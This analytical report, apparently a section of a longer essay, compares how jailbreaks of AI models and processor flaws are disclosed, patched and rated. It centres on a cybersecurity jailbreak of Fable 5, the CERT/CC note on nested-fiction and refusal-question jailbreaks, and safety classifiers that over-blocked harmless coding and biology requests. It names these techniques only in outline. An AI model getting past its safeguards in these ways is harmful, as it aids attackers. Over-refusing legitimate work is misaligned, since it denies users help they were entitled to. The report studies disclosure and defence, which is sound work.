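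Several members of Congress questioned the order on other grounds. In a June 18 letter, they said it appeared to be "a significant new application of export control authorities" to advanced AI (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

### The new classifier

The two sides also disagreed about whether the jailbreak could be fixed. David Sacks, an administration adviser, wrote that the problem "should be easily resolved", and officials were reportedly asking for safeguards that nobody could bypass. Moussouris wrote that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without weakening the model for defenders.

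Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon for about two weeks and trained an improved classifier aimed at the behaviour in the report. The company said that the classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and that in the rest the model might give information that wasn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

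A developer can retrain a classifier much faster than a chip maker can repair a processor. Anthropic had its patch ready within three weeks of Amazon's discovery, whereas AMD took almost four months after the private report of Interrupt Injection to get a change into Linux.

The 99 per cent figure measures resistance to one technique, so it has the same weakness as the bookshop's 200 refusals. In its announcement, Anthropic gives no success rate for people who knew about the new classifier and adapted to it. Anthropic says researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That is some independent support, but the judgement was general and applied equally to the old safeguards, which Amazon's researchers had got past.

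If a safeguard failed independently on 1 per cent of attempts, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after 69 attempts. Offline monitoring is meant to catch such repeated attempts. For Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping customers' data for a mandatory 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks, a change that it said had real downsides with customers.

The patch also caused the harm to defenders that Moussouris had predicted, although Anthropic did not say how much. The new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When this happened, users were notified and Opus 4.8 answered instead of Fable 5. Anthropic's own tests showed that Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit demonstration. If Anthropic was right that the report involved nothing more than this, the patch added little protection and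 made Fable 5 less useful to programmers.

Anthropic classed the Amazon finding as a minor jailbreak, and its later list of what the classifiers should block mostly supports this. Anthropic considers it benign to repair simple or known vulnerabilities and low-risk to find vulnerabilities that other tools can also find. But it classes exploit development as high-risk and intends to block it, so the one exploit demonstration is harder to dismiss. On the severity scale Anthropic drafted afterwards, a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools gets the lowest rating.

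The classifier targets a behaviour, not just a wording, so it may have closed a whole variant. It is still a mitigation, because the model retains the ability to find vulnerabilities, which Anthropic wants to preserve for people who repair software. Anthropic still considered full robustness probably impossible and expected people to find many minor jailbreaks and some narrow harmful ones.

### Did the patch hold?

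Neither Anthropic nor the press coverage of Fable 5's later updates describes anyone breaking the June classifier, but this is only weak evidence that it held. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in July, but its test could have missed a narrow one like Amazon's. Someone who got past the classifier might also have reported it privately, through a programme that Anthropic opened for such reports when the model returned.

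Anthropic then changed the rule that the jailbreak had broken. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports that the cybersecurity safeguards in the next version, Fable 5.1, produced 60 per cent fewer false positives. Anthropic attributed part of this to its decision to let Fable 5.1 find software vulnerabilities, though not develop exploits for them. Amazon's researchers had mostly got the model to find ordinary vulnerabilities, which would therefore no longer count as a bypass.

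Some of the reduction thus came from allowing more requests rather than from a classifier that was better at telling them apart. Similarly, Linux developers restored some speed for Firefox users in 2022 by accepting more of the risk from speculative execution.

Fable 5.1 was also more capable at security work than its predecessor, so Anthropic chose a wider safety margin while it worked on the classifiers, according to its technical report on the model. The classifiers produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch but were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. The company had found no evidence of a jailbreak in its most severe category. A jailbreak like Amazon's would fall far below that category, so this finding does not show whether minor jailbreaks had become rarer.

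### Revising the biology safeguards

The biology classifier shows how a developer can reduce false positives without being prompted by a jailbreak. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because its tests suggested that the model could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon. A weaker classifier could have led to catastrophe, and waiting for a precise one would have delayed the release of the whole model by weeks or months.

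Harmful and useful requests are hard to separate in this field. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, researchers isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A request for help with either could look like an attempt to make something dangerous, and a malicious user could present a dangerous project as ordinary research.

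On August 7, Anthropic released a new version of the classifier. The company had rewritten the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training examples from the revised rules and retrained the classifier on them. In Anthropic's tests, the system passed about 85 per cent fewer biology requests to a weaker model after the change.

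The change mostly helped doctors, nurses and people with everyday questions, such as what a laboratory result means. Anthropic acknowledged that professional researchers could not yet use Fable 5 for biology or drug development, because the classifier still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design. The company plans to give them access through a separate programme for trusted users.

Anthropic reported how much the number of blocked requests fell but gave no figure for the new classifier's resistance to attack. It said it had verified that the new classifier would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use research requests. FAR.AI tested the older, much broader classifier before the revision, so its results don't show how well the new one resists attack.

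| Change to the safeguards | Effect on harmless requests | Evidence about attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, June 9 | Safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions | No universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of testing |
| New cybersecurity classifier, July 1 | More blocks in routine coding, by an unstated amount | Reported technique blocked in over 99% of cases |
| New biology classifier, August 7 | About 85% fewer biology requests passed to a weaker model | Still "generally" triggers on harmful requests, no rate given |
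| Fable 5.1 | 60% fewer cybersecurity false positives | No jailbreak found in the most severe category |

Anthropic faced considerable commercial pressure to loosen the safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests to different AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions. Unlike chip buyers, who can't easily tell which patch is slowing a processor down, Fable 5 users see each interruption and can switch to a competitor. A developer therefore has a strong reason to narrow its safety margin after launch, even if the classifiers have not become more accurate.

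### Fixes by other developers

Other developers' fixes are less well documented, and outsiders often have to infer them from a model's behaviour. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 is the clearest example. *Do Anything Now* found that its behaviour changed between June and November 2023, but could not show what OpenAI had altered.

FAR.AI found that Grok 4.5 improved only in biology, which suggests another targeted fix. Here too, the results are the only evidence of the developer's work, and they could reflect either a deliberate patch or a side effect of other training.

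Fable 5's new classifier flagged ordinary debugging, much as GPT-3.5 and Claude v1.3 had refused harmless requests that looked like known jailbreaks. In each case the safeguard appears to have learned to recognise something that the attack shared with harmless requests. A class fix such as the parameterised query avoids this mistake because it does not depend on recognising attacks.

Three or four cases are too few to show how often patches succeed. Patches become public when something unusual happens, and Fable 5's case was very unusual because the government intervened. Amazon's researchers, Anthropic and federal testers worked on a single narrow jailbreak for two weeks, far more attention than most would get. Patches that work without attracting notice often go unrecorded, as they do with processors, and so do patches that failed before anyone outside the company noticed. To estimate a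 success rate, researchers would need a list of every jailbreak reported to a developer over some period, with the date of each patch and the result of a later adaptive attack on it.

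## How flaws are reported and rated, and how fixes reach users

A newly reported processor flaw usually gets a CVE identifier, a number in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. Meltdown is CVE-2017-5754, and the two original Spectre variants each have their own number. Researchers and journalists may use several nicknames for an attack, but readers can use the number to check whether two documents are about the same flaw.

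The flaw also gets a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The vendor publishes an advisory listing the affected products, as AMD did for Interrupt Injection. Linux's documentation explains each mitigation. A Linux computer also has a small file for each major processor flaw, which gives the machine's status as "Not affected", "Vulnerable", or "Mitigation" followed by the name of the patch in use.

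The US National Vulnerability Database gives Meltdown and both original Spectre variants the same severity score, 5.6, although Meltdown was much easier to remove. A status file shows whether a patch is switched on, but not whether it works. A Zen 2 machine could have reported Safe RET as an active mitigation for three years before researchers showed that interrupts defeat it.

### The CERT/CC note of April 2025

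Few jailbreaks have records like these. One exception is *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT/CC has passed reports of software flaws to vendors since 1988.

One of the two jailbreaks uses nested fictional scenarios and affected eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The other uses questions about how the model should refuse and affected seven of the eight. Each worked on different companies' models with almost the same wording, which CERT/CC took as a sign of a systemic weakness. This is some evidence of a shared cause but doesn't identify it. CERT/CC considered each jailbreak low in severity on its own.

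According to the note, various vendors had made statements and altered their services to stop the jailbreaks, but its entries for individual vendors don't confirm this. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral AI, OpenAI and X are all listed as "Unknown" with no statement, although CERT/CC had notified four of them seven weeks before publication. The note lists Microsoft's Copilot service as affected but has no entry for Microsoft.

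Only DeepSeek has a statement in the note. Its entry reads "Not Affected" for the first jailbreak, but the same note lists DeepSeek among the services on which that jailbreak worked. The company's statement called the problem a traditional jailbreak rather than an "architectural-level vulnerability" and promised to keep improving its protections. "Not affected" therefore doesn't seem to mean that the attack failed, whereas a chip maker that uses those words about Meltdown means that its chip doesn't have the flaw.

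The note doesn't list the affected model versions or describe what any company changed, or when. CERT/CC last revised it four days after publication, so it can't show whether the changes worked for long. A year later, FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro with a different jailbreak, published for the model's predecessor, and found that it still worked without modification (*Security Stress Test*, 2026).

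### Programmes for reporting jailbreaks

In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a specific route for reporting jailbreaks, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Gleave runs FAR.AI, and Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself, so both have a stake in better reporting.

Both companies pay researchers for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers must apply to join and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the company grades their findings against unpublished criteria. Anthropic's terms forbid participants from disclosing vulnerabilities, "even resolved ones", without its consent, so the agreements keep successful fixes secret as well as attacks.

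Some secrecy is justified because a working jailbreak of this kind is dangerous until the developer patches it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that a temporary embargo would be enough, as it usually is for processor flaws. Researchers could then describe the attack in general terms while keeping the prompts and harmful answers secret.

Anthropic opened a newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks after Fable 5's suspension. Anyone can report a jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing an agreement, publish the finding once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and tell other developers whose models are affected. The programme doesn't pay for reports.

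Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google explains that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", which makes jailbreaks sound more like Spectre than like ordinary bugs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The rapid-response experiments of 2024 support their argument for variants of known strategies, but not for new techniques.

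SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, asks people to report problems with its models by email. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent the company evidence of a universal jailbreak, including redacted screenshots of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suggest that some companies may avoid acknowledging reports because a written record could help someone sue them for negligence. The lack of a further reply doesn't show whether the company fixed the problem.

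One proposal is for an independent organisation, modelled on CERT/CC, that would take reports, notify every affected developer and publish how long each one took to fix its model. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems directly to CERT/CC. FLARE-AI still depends on developers choosing to respond, and most of the developers that CERT/CC contacted in 2025 gave it no statement.

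### Anthropic's draft severity scale

Anthropic published its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS) when Fable 5 returned. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What raises the score | What lowers the score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up | Existing tools already provide the same help |
| Breadth | The technique works for many kinds of attack | It works on a single vulnerability |
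| Ease of weaponisation | The model does most of the work | The attacker needs skilled prompting and many attempts |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or very easy to find | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

The total places a jailbreak at one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Mitchell (2026) gives two of Anthropic's examples in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. A publicly shared prompt that disables safeguards across many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4, and a database attack that appears in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

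The calculated level is a minimum. Assessors can raise it, for instance if one answer is exceptionally dangerous or if several jailbreaks are worse in combination. They can also raise it if the jailbreak exploits a fundamental capability and so has no near-term mitigation. Only this last rule in the scale addresses whether a jailbreak resembles Spectre. However, the final level combines how hard the jailbreak is to fix with how dangerous it is, so readers would need to know why an assessor raised it to tell the two apart.

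Ratings also depend on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software. If a jailbroken model had found it in December 2021, when the flaw became public and Anthropic assumes no other tool could find it, the jailbreak would have been severe. If a jailbroken model found it today, the jailbreak would rate CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell.

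The severity ratings take into account whether an attacker could get the same help from other tools. This is useful for deciding how urgently to respond, since an attacker gains little from a model that repeats what a free scanner does. But the safeguard fails in the same way whether or not other tools offer the same help, so the ratings are a poor guide to whether developers are fixing jailbreaks. The number of severe ratings could fall because safeguards had improved or only because other tools had caught up.

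Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, according to *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* in the newsletter Resilient Cyber. No other developer appears to have adopted it. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed a rating system in the style of CVSS. It grades capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, according to Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026). The criteria overlap with Anthropic's, but the system is still a proposal.

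0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a score from 0 to 10 that depends on how many vendors and models a jailbreak affects, how many subjects it works on and how dangerous the answers are. A jailbreak that works on every model tested gets four points for that alone. The CERT/CC jailbreaks would score high on this part, whereas affecting several vendors does not raise a jailbreak's score on the CJS scale.

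The security organisation OWASP is developing a broader system for AI vulnerabilities in general. The newsletter Resilient Cyber says OWASP would be a more credible host for a jailbreak scale than the companies whose models would be rated, although the newsletter's author helped found the OWASP project. The article also warns against deciding what to fix first from the severity score alone, as organisations mistakenly did with CVSS. A CVSS score doesn't reflect whether attackers are using a flaw or what they could reach with it. Similarly, the same jailbreak is much more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot.

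### How patches reach users

A developer that hosts its own model can change the safeguards for all its customers at once. When Fable 5 returned in July, users got the new cybersecurity classifier without installing anything. Anthropic changed the biology classifier in August but kept the name Fable 5. Tests from June and late August would therefore have been run against different safeguards. Anthropic announced both changes, but developers can make such changes without telling anyone.

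Some developers give each version of a model a dated label, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023. The label identifies the model but not necessarily the filters around it.

Processor patches take more steps to reach users. A chip loses its microcode updates when the power goes off, so the computer has to load them again each time it starts. The chip maker writes the update, and either the operating system loads it or the computer's manufacturer includes it in firmware, the built-in software that starts the machine. Other mitigations are changes to the operating system itself. Retpoline also requires developers to rebuild the software it protects.

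This process is slow, but it leaves a public trail because so many organisations take part. Microcode revisions are numbered, and anyone can read the changes to Linux. Problems caused by fixes also tend to become public. In January 2018, Intel told customers to stop installing its first microcode against Spectre v2 because it made some computers restart unexpectedly.

Some chips never get a patch. In April 2018, Intel dropped its plans to provide Spectre microcode for several older processor families, and owners could keep using those chips for as long as they worked. A company that hosts a model can switch off an old version everywhere, which also removes its weaknesses, but researchers can then no longer test that version. For example, nobody outside Anthropic can now test Fable 5 with the safeguards it had at launch, while Behrens could still measure processors from 2014 eight years later.

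Released model weights are more like old chips, because the developer can publish a safer version but cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded. The owner of an old computer usually wants a security patch because it protects them. But someone who downloads a model to misuse it has no reason to install a safer version, and can run the model without any safety classifier.

The developer of an open-weight model has to consider before release what an attacker could do with the weights. For *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, published in August 2025, OpenAI trained its open model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as a malicious user might. The resulting models still performed worse than o3, one of OpenAI's hosted models at the time. This kind of test measures how dangerous a model is once its safeguards have failed, so the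 result doesn't depend on later patches. Researchers can use released weights to repeat an old jailbreak test on exactly the same model.

### How the gaps distort the comparison

The public record understates a developer's success at patching when the developer blocks a jailbreak without announcing it, and overstates that success when a later unannounced change lets the jailbreak work again. Nobody can tell which error is more common without the developers' own records. Chip makers, including Intel, have also fixed some flaws quietly, but they have fewer opportunities to do so because other companies have to distribute many of their patches.

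Independent testers can fill part of the gap. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes safety results for each new model its researchers test, had 78 model reports by late November 2026. In its results, attacks seeking help with chemical weapons have a 1.4 per cent chance of success on a single attempt against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. A series of such results could reveal a large regression between releases, but it would not show which patch had failed and could miss changes a developer made to its filters between releases.

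A flaw may still be open even if no one has reported it. Someone who finds a jailbreak may have signed a non-disclosure agreement or may have no one to report it to. Probing for harmful answers also breaks developers' usage policies, so a researcher may fear legal trouble. An attacker who wants to keep using a jailbreak benefits from keeping it secret. The published cases therefore overrepresent jailbreaks whose finders wanted attention or could get permission to publish.

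Broken jailbreak patches are especially hard to identify from outside. Trujillo and Yan could read the code for Safe RET, find the assumption it relied on and show that the assumption was false. When someone jailbreaks a hosted model, outsiders usually can't tell whether the attack defeated a patch, used a route that no patch covered or worked because the developer had relaxed a rule. The hardware record would therefore contain more broken patches even if jailbreak patches failed just as often.

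Counts of variants are also unreliable because jailbreaks have no shared catalogue. Researchers may give the same technique different names or use one name for unrelated attacks. The person who reported CERT/CC's first jailbreak called it Inception, also the name of the 2023 attack on AMD processors.
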